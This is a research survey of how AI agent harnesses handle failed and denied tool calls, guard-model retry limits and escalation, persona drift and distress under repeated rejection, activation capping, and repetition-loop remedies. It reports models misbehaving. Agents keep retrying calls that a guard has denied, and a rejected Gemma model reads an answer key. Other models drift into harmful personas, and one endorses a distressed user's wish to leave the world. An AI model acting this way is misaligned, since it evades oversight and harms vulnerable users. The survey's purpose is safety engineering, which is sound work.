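Deleting the failed call from the context multiplied exact repeats by 2.6. Deletion restores the context that produced the call, so with greedy decoding the model writes it again and the harness deletes it again until the steps run out. A plain retry after a rollback has the same weakness. Random sampling would add some variation, so the result applies most directly to agents that run at a temperature of zero or close to it. Gumaan concludes that the context has to change after a failure, but not by keeping the failed call in it.

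Describing the failed call instead of quoting it meets both conditions. The harness has the error type, so it can write that attempt 1 failed because `find_contact` did not recognize an argument name, and leave out the call. In the controlled measurements on all six models, this removed 76% of the increase in log-probability. Exact greedy repeats fell to 0% in five models and 2% in the sixth. In two of the models, Gumaan also tried a bare note that attempt 1 had failed. It worked at least as well, so the benefit comes from leaving out the call rather than from the explanation.

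The description can't stop a model from making the same call again, because the task and the list of tools that led to it are still in the context. It may also omit a detail that the model needs to correct its mistake.

To ban a failed call, the software compares the newest tokens with the stored call. If they match everything except the call's last token, the software bans that token. It bans the last token rather than the first because a corrected call usually begins the same way.

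The ban stops exact repeats of a call but doesn't help the model find one that works. In one task, the model wrote the same failing call five times under the standard harness. Under the ban, it kept the call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, and every new version failed too. A safety system can't use such a ban as a permission check and still has to evaluate each new call.

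In the controlled measurements, telling the model not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability of a repeat. But the model solved 14 of the 24 tasks with this instruction, compared with 10 without it, and Gumaan doesn't offer a firm explanation. Neither the description nor the ban increased the number of solved tasks. Besides repeating calls, the model wrote ordinary prose instead of a required tool call in 18% of its actions.

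### From errors to denials

Gumaan studied calls that failed, not calls that a safety system refused. The closest cases were attempts to write to a read-only system file, which produced the most negative gains, from −30 to −52 in the five models with results. But Gumaan made these calls by substituting a file that the task didn't mention, so they were probably much less likely than the other mistakes to begin with, and may have stayed unlikely.

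The results also don't show what happens in models larger than those tested. Within each family, the effect was weaker in the larger models. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero effect at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, depending on which one is left out. Gumaan therefore advises against using the line as a forecast.

Larger models still repeat unsuccessful calls. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, on 580 agent tasks. Repeated calls to the same unsuitable tool made up 20% to 32% of the failures, depending on the model. This category covers repeats for any reason, so these figures don't show that copying caused them.

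In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about denials. Their system checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, before the call can run. They tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. In one version, the model received only a notice that the call had not run. In the other, the notice also named the rule and included a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

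| | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Denials followed by the same call and another denial | 30% | 22% |
| Tasks solved | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Feedback reduced the average number of attempts per denied action from about 1.6 to 1.4. The increase in recoveries is unlikely to be due to chance, but the increase in solved tasks could be. Even with feedback, agents never properly completed about nine in ten denied actions, although many of these were actions they should not have completed.

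These results seem to conflict with Gumaan's finding that more detailed messages hardly matter, possibly because the studies made different comparisons. Gumaan varied the detail of an error message, while Sankar and colleagues compared an explanation with no explanation, and their hints often pointed to a different action. Model size may matter too. In the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, 22% of denials were followed by an identical denied call even with feedback.

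The agents also sampled at a temperature of 1, so they could vary their next step even after an uninformative denial. Four of the five models ran with a presence penalty, a form of repetition penalty, which may have reduced repeats in both versions. An agent with greedy decoding and no penalty might repeat itself more.

Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 policy denials from both versions by what the agent would have needed to do next.

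| What the agent needed to do | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use one of its own tools | 534 |
| Complete an earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Change a value in the call | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy rules the action out | 153 |

In about a fifth of the cases, any further attempt would have been wrong, so a message that always encourages the agent to correct its call would be misleading. In another 483 cases, the agent had not completed an earlier step or obtained the customer's approval, and the same call could become acceptable once it had done so. A permanent ban on every denied call would block these repeats, so a harness that uses bans should lift them when the missing condition is met.

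Software can sometimes turn a blocked call into an allowed one. For the 252 denials caused by a wrong value, Sankar and colleagues searched for a small change that would preserve the customer's intent and satisfy the policy. The search succeeded in 88 cases, typically within 2 milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund to the order's original payment method. Because the search ran after the tasks had ended, the agents never received the suggestions, and the suggestions' effect on repeated calls is unknown.

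### Rules that leave no way forward

Sometimes the agent can't comply because the rule is faulty. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written company policies into rules that ordinary software could enforce. One retail policy told agents to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so. The rule therefore blocked the only two tools that could authenticate a customer, which look customers up by email address or by name and postcode.

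Under this rule, no retail conversation could succeed. A clear explanation of the denial would not help. The agent would learn that it must authenticate the customer, but when it tried to, it would receive the same denial. An evaluator who counted only repeated calls might blame the model for a loop that the rule made unavoidable.

The repair keeps the requirement but exempts the two lookup tools. Yu and colleagues automated this with software that finds the tools that can satisfy each rule's condition and exempts them from that rule. The software also rejects rules whose condition no available tool can satisfy, such as an authentication requirement in a system with no authentication tool. When they switched off all their checks in a test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

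The deadlock check examines one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. It also can't detect a rule that runs without error but reverses the policy's purpose. For example, a telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate.

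Yu and colleagues found this error by applying the rules to recordings of an agent that had run without them. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. Developers can run this test before deployment, but a blocked request in a successful conversation only suggests that the rule may be wrong, because an agent can complete a task and still break the policy.

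### Retry limits and escalation

An agent may keep trying even when the rule blocking it is correct and explained. The system built by Yu and colleagues returns the rule and the relevant policy text with each denial. In two test runs with Llama-3.3-70B, the system refused all 82 of the agent's attempts to change something, but the agent kept trying. The runs ended only because the conversation exceeded the model's context limit of 131,000 tokens.

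*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) sets a fixed limit on how many times an agent can retry after a blocked action. A guard model reviews each action that the agent proposes on a desktop computer. If the guard blocks an action, it returns a short reason, and the agent can propose up to two alternatives. If the guard rejects those too, the run ends.

Two of the 45 tasks reached this limit. It stopped one task that had ended unsafely without the guard and one that had succeeded safely. Overall, safe successes stayed at 28 with the guard, while unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. These numbers are too small to estimate how often a retry limit would stop legitimate work.

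Naik and colleagues also allow two retries with corrective feedback, but then block the call permanently and alert a person, who receives the full history of the conversation and the guard's objections. In their test with Claude Opus 4.5, the agent succeeded on 30 of the 151 tasks it had failed without the guard, and the guard wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 tasks the agent had completed without it.

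This guard checks for missing arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary calls, not dangerous actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the guard and the judge of success, which could bias the results toward the guarded agent. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, a company that sells an agent platform. The results don't show how many cases reached a person or what that person decided. Neither group compared different retry limits, so two retries is a reasonable starting point but hasn't been shown to be the best limit.

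No experiment has tested all of these measures together, but the results support a notice like this invented one: "Attempt 1 blocked: the customer has not approved this refund. Ask for approval before requesting it again. If the next attempt is blocked, a supervisor will review the case." It leaves out the denied call and gives the model something different to do. The evidence supports four design choices:

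- **A reason.** The notice names the unmet requirement in a short description. The harness can keep the exact call in a log outside the model's context, because quoting it again encourages copying.
- **An allowed next step.** The notice tells the agent which condition to meet or which permitted action to take. If the policy rules the action out, the next step is to tell the user or to continue with another part of the task.
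- **A retry limit.** The harness counts attempts at the same action, even if the wording of the call changes. Otherwise, each minor variation would start a new count.
- **Escalation to a person.** After the last attempt, the action stays blocked and a person receives the history, including the exact calls. That person can also correct a faulty rule such as the authentication deadlock, which the agent has no legitimate means of fixing.

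## Repeated rejection and the loss of the assistant persona

When a guard keeps blocking an agent's tool calls, the repeated rejections can lead the agent to try the same call again and can also change the persona in which the model writes. The best evidence for this change in persona comes from chat models whose users rejected their answers, rather than from safety systems.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes persona drift as a model gradually leaving its assistant character, though its text can stay fluent. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and altered its activations. The model introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

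In persona collapse, a model loses both its assistant character and its coherence. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) includes a response that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, wrote after a user repeatedly rejected its answers to a puzzle. The response contains the words "what am trying do doing!" and ends in a row of crying faces.

Both kinds of failure can occur without a loop. Alex Carter's introduction contains no repetition, and most of Gemma's broken response consists of new fragments rather than repeated text. A loop can also occur without either failure. For example, a model can repeat one row of a table until it reaches the length limit without changing character.

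### Rejecting every answer

Soligo and colleagues gave nine models tasks and rejected every answer, whatever it was. Most tasks were number puzzles with no solution. In one, the model had to reach 156 using 4, 6, 25 and 100 without producing 150 at any step, and was falsely told that a solution existed. Other tasks were simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, or requests taken from real conversations.

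The rejections were scripted. Most were neutral (for example, "No, that's not right. Try again."), but some were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. Conversations lasted three, five or eight turns, and each model produced about 4,000 responses at a temperature of 1. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, found the most negative passage in each response and rated its frustration from 0 to 10. The researchers counted scores of 5 or more as high. A second judge rescored 260 responses and gave a score within one point of the first judge's in 78% of cases.

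In the eight-turn puzzles, Gemma 3 27B's average score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the last. More than 70% of its eight-turn runs reached high frustration, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. The eight-turn test included only 200 responses from each model, too few to distinguish between very low rates.

Most models' responses stayed calm. When a user kept rejecting its answers about a "De Monsa rule", Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it didn't know of such a rule and wouldn't invent one. GPT-5.2 eventually wrote that it should stop pretending to have a solution to a number puzzle. Neither response gave the user the requested answer, but both were coherent and consistent with the assistant persona.

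The script also differs from what a safety system would do. A guard that rolls back a response usually deletes the rejected text, and a well-designed tool denial states the unmet condition instead of telling the model to think harder. The figures for Gemma therefore show that rejection can destabilize a model, but not how often a guard would do so.

### From fluent distress to broken text

The 70% figure for Gemma isn't a rate of persona collapse, because the frustration scale combines emotional intensity with loss of coherence. Gemma could score 6 with a grammatical sentence about "failing spectacularly", which is closer to drift than to collapse. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 7 when it apologized at length for its "frankly astounding inability" to solve a puzzle, but neither Gemini model became incoherent.

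In one of the most extreme responses, the model writes that it is breaking down and that the puzzle has no solution. It then produces a long run of sad faces, followed by what looks like a sum that repeatedly adds 100 without reaching a result. A repetition loop and persona collapse occur together here, but Soligo and colleagues didn't count loops, so the example doesn't show how often the two coincide.

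The scale can't provide that count either. The judge's instructions use the same distressed sentence written four times as an example of a score of 9 or 10, so repetition can itself raise the score. To separate distress from repetition, an evaluator would need to rate tone and coherence separately and run a loop detector on the same responses.

Different models may also collapse at different levels of distress. In an earlier test with a different judge, Soligo and colleagues replied to every response with only "Incorrect." By the fifth turn, 34.2% of Gemma's responses and 20.3% of those from Phi-4-Multimodal, a smaller Microsoft model, scored 5 or more for distress. At scores of 7 and 8, Phi's text had turned into garbled syntax and symbols, while Gemma still wrote understandable sentences.

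### The effect of the model's own replies

Repeated rejection keeps a model on a task it can't solve, so the researchers tested whether difficulty alone could explain the distress. When they replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue" and "Okay", frustration on the impossible puzzles stayed at about 1.7 from turn to turn.

Another version kept the rejections but replaced the model's earlier replies with a note that the software had omitted them. A further version put the whole conversation into a single user message. The table gives the results for the puzzles.

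| What the model received | Responses with high frustration |
|---|---|
| Rejections and its own earlier replies | About 80% at turn 5 |
| Rejections, with its earlier replies hidden | About 14% at turn 5 |
| Neutral messages and its earlier replies | Almost none |
| The full conversation in one message | 77% at turn 8 |

Rejection starts the rise in frustration, and the model's own replies greatly amplify it. This resembles self-reinforcement, although the model continues a tone rather than repeating an exact phrase. Hiding the replies removed both the emotional language and the record of failed attempts, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the replies matters.

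The result gives safety designers a reason to be careful with inserted apologies. Several can accumulate in one response under the rollback system CARE, and in a model prone to distress, they might have the same effect as the model's own earlier apologies. CARE's quality scores don't measure tone separately, so they can't show whether this happens. Inserting a neutral sentence about how the answer will continue, instead of an apology, would avoid the problem.

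A model's conduct may also change along with its tone. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, found that plain rejection made Gemma 3 27B more frustrated and more likely to break rules. The rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. They call their results preliminary, but conclude that evaluators should also start tests from conversations that already contain successes and failures, because a fresh conversation covers only one state of the model. This applies to any test of an intervention.

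### Training and reassurance

Soligo and colleagues traced much of the difference between models to post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. They had several models continue truncated versions of 20 frustrated Gemma responses, which another model had paraphrased so that Gemma's style would not influence the results. Before post-training, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continued the text in broadly similar ways. Post-training made Gemma more likely to express distress and the other two less likely. When the opening was neutral, 6% of the post-trained Gemma model's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 2% before post-training and none for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo models.

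They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one response over another, on 280 pairs of responses. Each pair had a frustrated and a calm response to the same puzzle after the same number of turns. This cut the average share of high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to ordinary questions outside the training data, and scores on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning did not fall.

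Training the model to imitate 650 calm responses did not reduce its distress, and one version slightly increased it. Its responses to the number puzzles in one test grew from 447 to 1,074 words on average, which may have left more room for emotional language. The judge's ratings of calmness were also imperfect, as one response rated 0 included the words "I feel terrible".

Reassuring prompts had a weaker effect. The researchers told Gemma at the start that it was naturally calm, and with each rejection they added that either finding a solution or proving the puzzle impossible would be a win. In three-turn conversations, the average frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2. But 10.5% of responses still reached high frustration, a higher rate than any model outside the Gemma and Gemini families had without reassurance.

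The reassurance also included permission to stop looking for a solution, so the improvement may not come from the kind words alone. A safety notice could include similar permission without commenting on the model's mood.

Training was much better at preventing a breakdown than at reversing one. When the researchers gave the retrained model a badly distressed response to continue, 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration. None of the models they tested recovered reliably. Even after training a model to stay calm, developers still have to consider what happens when distressed text from elsewhere enters its context.

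Soligo and colleagues also checked whether the training had only taught Gemma to hide its distress. Training only the layers from 40 onward had little effect, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them. A measure of emotion-related words in the middle layers fell, even when the retrained model processed the original frustrated responses. These results suggest the training changed more than the final choice of words. But the researchers warn that a more capable model might learn to suppress the language and keep the internal state, which would remove a useful warning sign.

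### Measuring distance from the assistant

A frustration scale can't detect a model that has calmly become someone else. Lu and colleagues looked for a more general measure in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They computed what they call the Assistant Axis in four steps:

1. They listed 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and wrote five prompts for each with the help of another model.
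2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. It also answered the questions as its ordinary self.
3. A judge removed responses that did not express the role. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in the remaining responses, which gave a vector for each role.
4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the average for the ordinary assistant.

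The last step uses only responses in which the model played the role fully:

Assistant Axis = average for the assistant − average for the roles

Projecting an activation onto this direction gives a single number, which is high when the model is close to its usual assistant character. Because the subtraction would produce some direction even if the distinction were unimportant within the model, Lu and colleagues also looked for the main way the role vectors differed from one another, leaving the assistant out. In all three models, the resulting direction had fantastical characters at one end and roles such as reviewer or analyst at the other. The ordinary assistant lay near the reviewers and analysts.

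Part of the axis exists before a model learns to be an assistant. The researchers steered two base models, which had not gone through post-training, toward the assistant end. The models' self-descriptions were then more often of therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Post-training seems to build on these human characters and add the identity of an AI.

### Conversations that cause drift

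Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas to see when models move along the axis. Three other models took turns playing the user. The tested models mostly stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The model drifted most when users pressed it to reflect on its own nature, asked it to describe experiences, requested a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress. It stayed in character during practical requests, technical questions and editing. In one of the messages that caused drift, the user accused the model of still hedging, which is a kind of rejection. But Lu and colleagues didn't test rejection separately, so Gemma 3's breakdown and this drift may involve different changes inside the model.

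Drift isn't always cumulative. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. In one conversation, Qwen had taken on a harmful role and consistently complied with harmful requests. After a series of practical questions brought it back to the assistant's range, it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

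Models may behave differently in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Coding conversations of up to 15 turns are therefore weak evidence that an agent will stay in character over hundreds of steps.

Compaction, in which software shortens the older part of a session to save space, did not reliably reset the drift. A single anchor message largely restored the assistant's usual manner. It also improved models that had barely drifted, so it probably works as a general reminder rather than a correction for drift. For a safety system, one anchor message may be less disruptive than changing the model's activations at every token.

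A model can be far from the assistant persona without being dangerous. Lu and colleagues gave models a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. Distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But the angel and demon roles were at similar distances, and the demon answered harmfully more often. A model's position on the axis can therefore indicate that it has left its usual character, but not which character has replaced it.

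### Steering away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues also steered the models away from the assistant persona and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Moderate steering made Llama and Qwen more likely to claim a human name and past, while Gemma tended to take on nonhuman characters. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma adopted a theatrical, mystical style. When asked to act as a judge, Gemma replied, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". Qwen sometimes shifted toward a mystical voice too.

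These responses are fluent and often answer the question in some sense, so they could pass a coherence check. They also share a style, which shows that strong steering doesn't leave the model neutral once the assistant persona is gone. The researchers found that output quality fell at sufficiently high strengths, so the same steering can first cause persona drift and then damage the text itself.

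Steering a model toward the assistant persona reduced harmful answers when it was asked to play a harmful character. In most cases, the model still addressed the topic but gave harmless advice, and refusals became only slightly more common.

### Activation capping

Activation capping sets a minimum for the projection onto the Assistant Axis. If h is the model's activation at a layer, v is the axis and τ is the threshold, the software replaces h with

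h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where h · v is the projection. If the projection is at or above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the software adds just enough of v to raise it to the threshold.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3. An activation of (1, 0.5) has a projection of 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, which is 2 below the threshold. The software adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (2.2, 2.1), whose projection is exactly 3. An activation of (3, 4) has a projection of 5, so the software leaves it unchanged.

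The correction is exact only if v has a length of 1, as Lambert (2026) specifies when deriving the formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a developer forgot to rescale an axis of length 2, the software would change the projection by four times the intended amount, turning a small deviation into a large one in the opposite direction.

Constant steering with a strength of 2 would have the same effect on the first activation in the example, but it would also push the second from 5 to 7. Capping leaves acceptable tokens alone, as do the selective methods that Herbster and colleagues tested, which caused substantially less repetition than constant steering in long conversations. Its corrections are also only as large as the deviation, and they stop once the model returns to its usual character. Constant steering continues after that, which matters most in a long response.

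The same applies across layers. Steering that adds a fixed vector at 16 layers shifts the activations 16 times. With capping, a correction at an early layer can leave less for later layers to correct. But capping still changes the activations at every step if they would otherwise keep leaving the allowed range, so being conditional does not by itself make it harmless.

The "normal range" depends on the threshold. Lu and colleagues pooled the projections from assistant and role-playing responses and got the best results with a cap at the 25th percentile, the value that a quarter of the projections fall below. This value was close to the average for ordinary assistant responses, so the cap probably makes small corrections to many of them as well as large corrections to unusual responses. A lower threshold would leave more text unchanged but allow more drift.

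### Effects on harm and ability

Capping had to cover several layers to be useful. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. On 1,100 prompts designed to draw out harmful behavior through a persona, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. Without it, the three models gave harmful responses to 65% to 89% of such prompts. A 60% reduction would still leave about 26% to 36%, so capping can't replace other safeguards.

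Overall performance did not fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved the scores. But the researchers chose the layers and the threshold partly by comparing results on these same prompts and tests, so the results could be less favorable on new ones. They also did not report loop rates, and a model could repeat itself while staying within the permitted range.

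The tests also provide little evidence about creative writing. Requests for a particular literary voice were among the causes of drift, so a cap might weaken the voice the user wanted. Developers should test such requests separately, because a legitimate character and an unwanted one can be equally far from the assistant persona.

Lu and colleagues also replayed several conversations in which drift had led to harm. In one, Llama had become a distressed user's only companion and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognized the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The replays reused the original user messages, although a real user might have responded differently to the changed answers. All the conversations used open models without a separate reasoning stage, so the results may not carry over to current reasoning models.

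No one has run a comparable test of capping on the breakdowns that rejection caused in Gemma 3. Researchers could replay the puzzle conversations with and without the cap and measure frustration, coherence and loops separately. Developers could also record the projection without changing it. Lu and colleagues suggest using it as a live measure of drift. A safety system could then intervene only after the model has clearly departed from the assistant persona.

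## Getting a model out of a loop

An operator whose model has started to repeat itself can work through five steps:

1. Detect the loop and pause the response.
2. Lift any safety intervention that is still active, such as steering or a token ban.
3. Delete the repeated text and rewind the cache.
4. Resume with a changed context or different sampling settings.
5. If the loop returns, end the response with a plain message.

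The evidence covers individual steps rather than the whole sequence, and several of the remedies can damage healthy text.

### Detecting the loop and lifting the intervention

Loops are self-reinforcing, so the later a detector catches one, the harder it is to escape. When Chen and Wang repeated sentences under top-p sampling at 0.9, half of the sentences had locked after 5 copies in some models and after as many as 71 in others. A detector that reacts to five copies can act before most sentences lock, except in the models that lock fastest.

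Acting too early doesn't work either. *LoopGuard* describes a system that removes entries from the key-value cache when a small model starts to loop. The system checks the last 256 tokens for three signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a run of about six tokens that each had a probability above 90%. It removes entries only if at least two signs are present and the repetition persists. *LoopGuard* compares this rule with simpler ones on prompts designed to cause loops.

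| When the system prunes the cache | Responses that looped | Interventions per response |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 0 |
| All the time | 79.8% | 12.5 |
| When the model's confidence stays high | 35.4% | 7.6 |
| When several signs agree | 1.3% | 4.8 |

Constant pruning disturbed normal text and failed to stop most loops. High confidence alone was a poor trigger for intervention because models also predict ordinary formatting with high confidence.

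After the alarm, the operator should lift any safety intervention that is still active, though the evidence for this step is indirect. A token ban can block the only remaining way out of a loop, and strong steering can leave the model with only a few likely words. If either is sustaining the loop, deleting text won't help for long, because the intervention will also affect whatever the model writes next.

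Lifting a safety measure risks producing unsafe text, so the guard model should stay on, and the new text should stay in a hidden buffer until it passes the guard's check. If the measure is too important to lift even under those conditions, the operator should end the response.

### Returning to text before the loop

Models write worse when they continue damaged text. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, for an art installation in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct endlessly continues a Joseph Conrad novella from the last ten passages it wrote. The text often left the story, became incoherent or repetitive, or switched to the apologies and refusals of an AI assistant. A judge model rated 82% of new passages as clean when all ten earlier passages were clean, and 28% when all ten were degenerate.

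The researchers took these contexts from existing runs rather than damaging clean text, so other differences between the contexts may explain part of the gap. Their definition of degenerate text also covers much more than loops. But the gap is large enough to justify deleting bad text before the model continues.

At a minimum, the software should delete all but one copy of the repeated span. Cutting the text back to the last passage that made progress is safer, because a model can restate the same idea in different words before it starts repeating exact words.

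*LoopGuard* edits the cache without deleting any visible text. When it detects a loop, it keeps the first 32 tokens, an even sample of the older context, and part of the recent text with the repeated blocks removed. If the loop soon returns, it keeps less of the recent text. In two models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, it reduced the share of looping responses from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%. In a separate test of questions that require several facts from a long text, it scored slightly higher than the ordinary cache (53.61 compared with 50.49).

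These figures count only loops that lasted almost to the 2,500-token limit. Most responses needed three to five interventions, so the loop often came back before the response ended. The repeated lines stay in the output unless other software removes them.

The pruning could also weaken safety instructions. Only the first 32 tokens are sure to be kept, so a rule later in a long system prompt could lose most of its tokens. A safety system that uses this method should protect the whole system prompt from pruning.

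### Trying again with a different context

Deleting the repeated text may not be enough on its own, because greedy decoding will produce the same loop again from the same context. With random sampling, software can generate several continuations and choose among them.

Wei and colleagues tested such retries without deleting the damaged passages. They trained a probe to recognize degenerate text from the model's activations. When the probe rated a new passage as more likely degenerate than not, the software discarded it and sampled another, up to eight times. If every attempt failed, it kept the least degenerate one. This raised the share of clean continuations by 14.6 percentage points.

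Retries helped least with incoherent text, the category that includes loops, where the gain was 5.3 points. The gain was 11.6 points when the story had drifted and 19.0 points when assistant text had intruded. A separate test of long runs gave better results, but it relied on rejecting bad passages from the start. In the longest runs, 19% to 50% of passages were degenerate with the probe, compared with 79% to 92% without it.

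When the probe's training examples of good text came only from the model, it classified 70% of Conrad's own prose as degenerate. The researchers added Conrad's paragraphs to the good examples to correct this. A safety system with a similar probe could discard a user's poem or writing in dialect if its training examples of good text included nothing similar.

If the model loops because it doesn't know how to continue, retrying the same request is unlikely to help. The operator can instead change the task, for example by supplying the missing fact, asking for a shorter list or letting the model leave entries blank. This follows from the earlier experiments, in which models repeated answers once they ran out of facts. The operator can do this without telling the model that it has been looping, which would put the repeated phrase back into the context.

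### Bounded and growing penalties

A repetition penalty can end a loop only if it can become large enough. A presence penalty is bounded because it subtracts the same fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared, no matter how often.

To see why a bounded penalty can fail, let q be the original probability of the loop token and d the penalty. If the penalty affects only that token, its new log-odds are

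ln(q / (1 − q)) − d

Top-p sampling at 0.9 locks the position if this value is at least ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. Chen and Wang use this threshold to calculate the original probability at which a lock is certain.

| Penalty, in logits | Lock is certain from a probability of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.9945 |

A lock can occur at a lower probability if the alternatives have also appeared before, because the penalty then lowers their logits too. Even a penalty of 3 is too weak for many established loops, in which the typical token has a probability of 99.8% or more. In ten of the eleven models that Chen and Wang tested, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of the repeated units locked.

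A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each earlier appearance of a token, so it can keep growing as the token repeats. Suppose the loop token has log-odds of 10, and none of the alternatives has appeared before. The penalty has to exceed 7.8 to give the model about a 10% chance of choosing a different token. That takes 16 copies at 0.5 per appearance, or 79 at 0.1.

The penalty works only if the software counts a token's appearances over enough text. By default, llama.cpp looks back 64 tokens, which can contain at most six appearances of a token that occurs once in a repeating 12-token sentence. At 0.5 per appearance, the penalty on that token stops growing at 3. In the same ten models, 56% to 99% of the units stayed locked with this short window, and none did when the penalty covered the whole context.

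A frequency penalty over the whole context also lowers the logits of common words. In Llama-3.1-8B's structured responses, a penalty of 0.1 per appearance reduced the number of loops that ran to the limit from 54 to 7. But the number of responses containing a loop rose from 58 to 85, and the share of requested items that the model produced fell from 66.1% to 43.3%.

### How DRY works and where it fails

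DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", avoids penalizing a word merely because it has appeared before. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, describe how it compares the end of the current text with earlier passages. If the latest tokens match an earlier passage, DRY penalizes the token that followed that passage. With the default settings in llama.cpp, a match of M tokens, where M is at least 2, gives a penalty of

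0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2)

Suppose the text so far is "Put down a mat. Put down a", and each word or full stop is one token. The last three tokens match the first three, so "mat" gets a penalty of 1.4 logits. If the model repeats the sentence anyway and reaches the same point again, the match is eight tokens long and the penalty is about 23 logits, which is enough to break almost any loop.

Many documents contain intentionally repeated formatting, so DRY treats line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks as sequence breakers. A match can't extend across a breaker, and DRY never penalizes the breakers themselves. Weidmann and colleagues found that removing the breakers made wrongful penalties on formatting tokens more than 23 times as common.

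Chen and Wang show that these breakers also cap the penalty. If the longest stretch between breakers has g tokens, where g is at least 3, the match can never exceed g − 1 tokens, so the largest possible penalty is

0.8 × 1.75^(g − 3)

Suppose a model keeps writing the line "Path: icy, no mat". The longest stretch without a colon or line break is "icy, no mat", which has four tokens if the comma counts as one, so the penalty never exceeds 1.4 logits, even after a thousand copies. JSON records, short lists and dialogue have many such breaks, and loops are most common in structured text.

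To test this, Chen and Wang inserted colons into repeated sentences at regular intervals. DRY left 61% of the previously locked units locked with a colon after every six tokens, and 0.2% with one after every eight. When they used semicolons, which are not breakers, none of the 2,843 locked units stayed locked. In ordinary generation with six models, all 199 loops that occurred under DRY had at most seven tokens between breakers.

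The evaluation by Weidmann and colleagues is more favorable to DRY because it uses a different measure, the share of tokens that extend an earlier match of at least four tokens. DRY reduced this share by 47% in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Random changes to the logits at the same rate had almost no effect, so the reduction depends on matching the text. But the measure also counts harmless reuse of phrases, and DRY directly penalizes the tokens it counts. The share can fall a great deal while some loops still run to the length limit.

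### Counting repeated continuations

Chen and Wang propose a count term that ignores breakers. It looks for earlier places where the same 24 tokens came just before the current position and counts how often each token followed them. If a token followed them c times, and c is at least 2, its penalty is

0.8 × 3^(c − 2)

The penalty grows from 0.8 to 2.4, 7.2 and 21.6 with successive copies. In the example with log-odds of 10, it lets the model leave a 12-token loop after seven copies, much sooner than the frequency penalties do. The software checks only the last 4,096 tokens, which limits the penalty, but this limit is far above what the measured loops required.

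Five models each wrote 360 structured responses under every setting. Chen and Wang tested the count term both as an addition to DRY and as a replacement for DRY's penalty on long matches.

| Sampling method | Responses with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| DRY with the count term | 34 | 0 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 |

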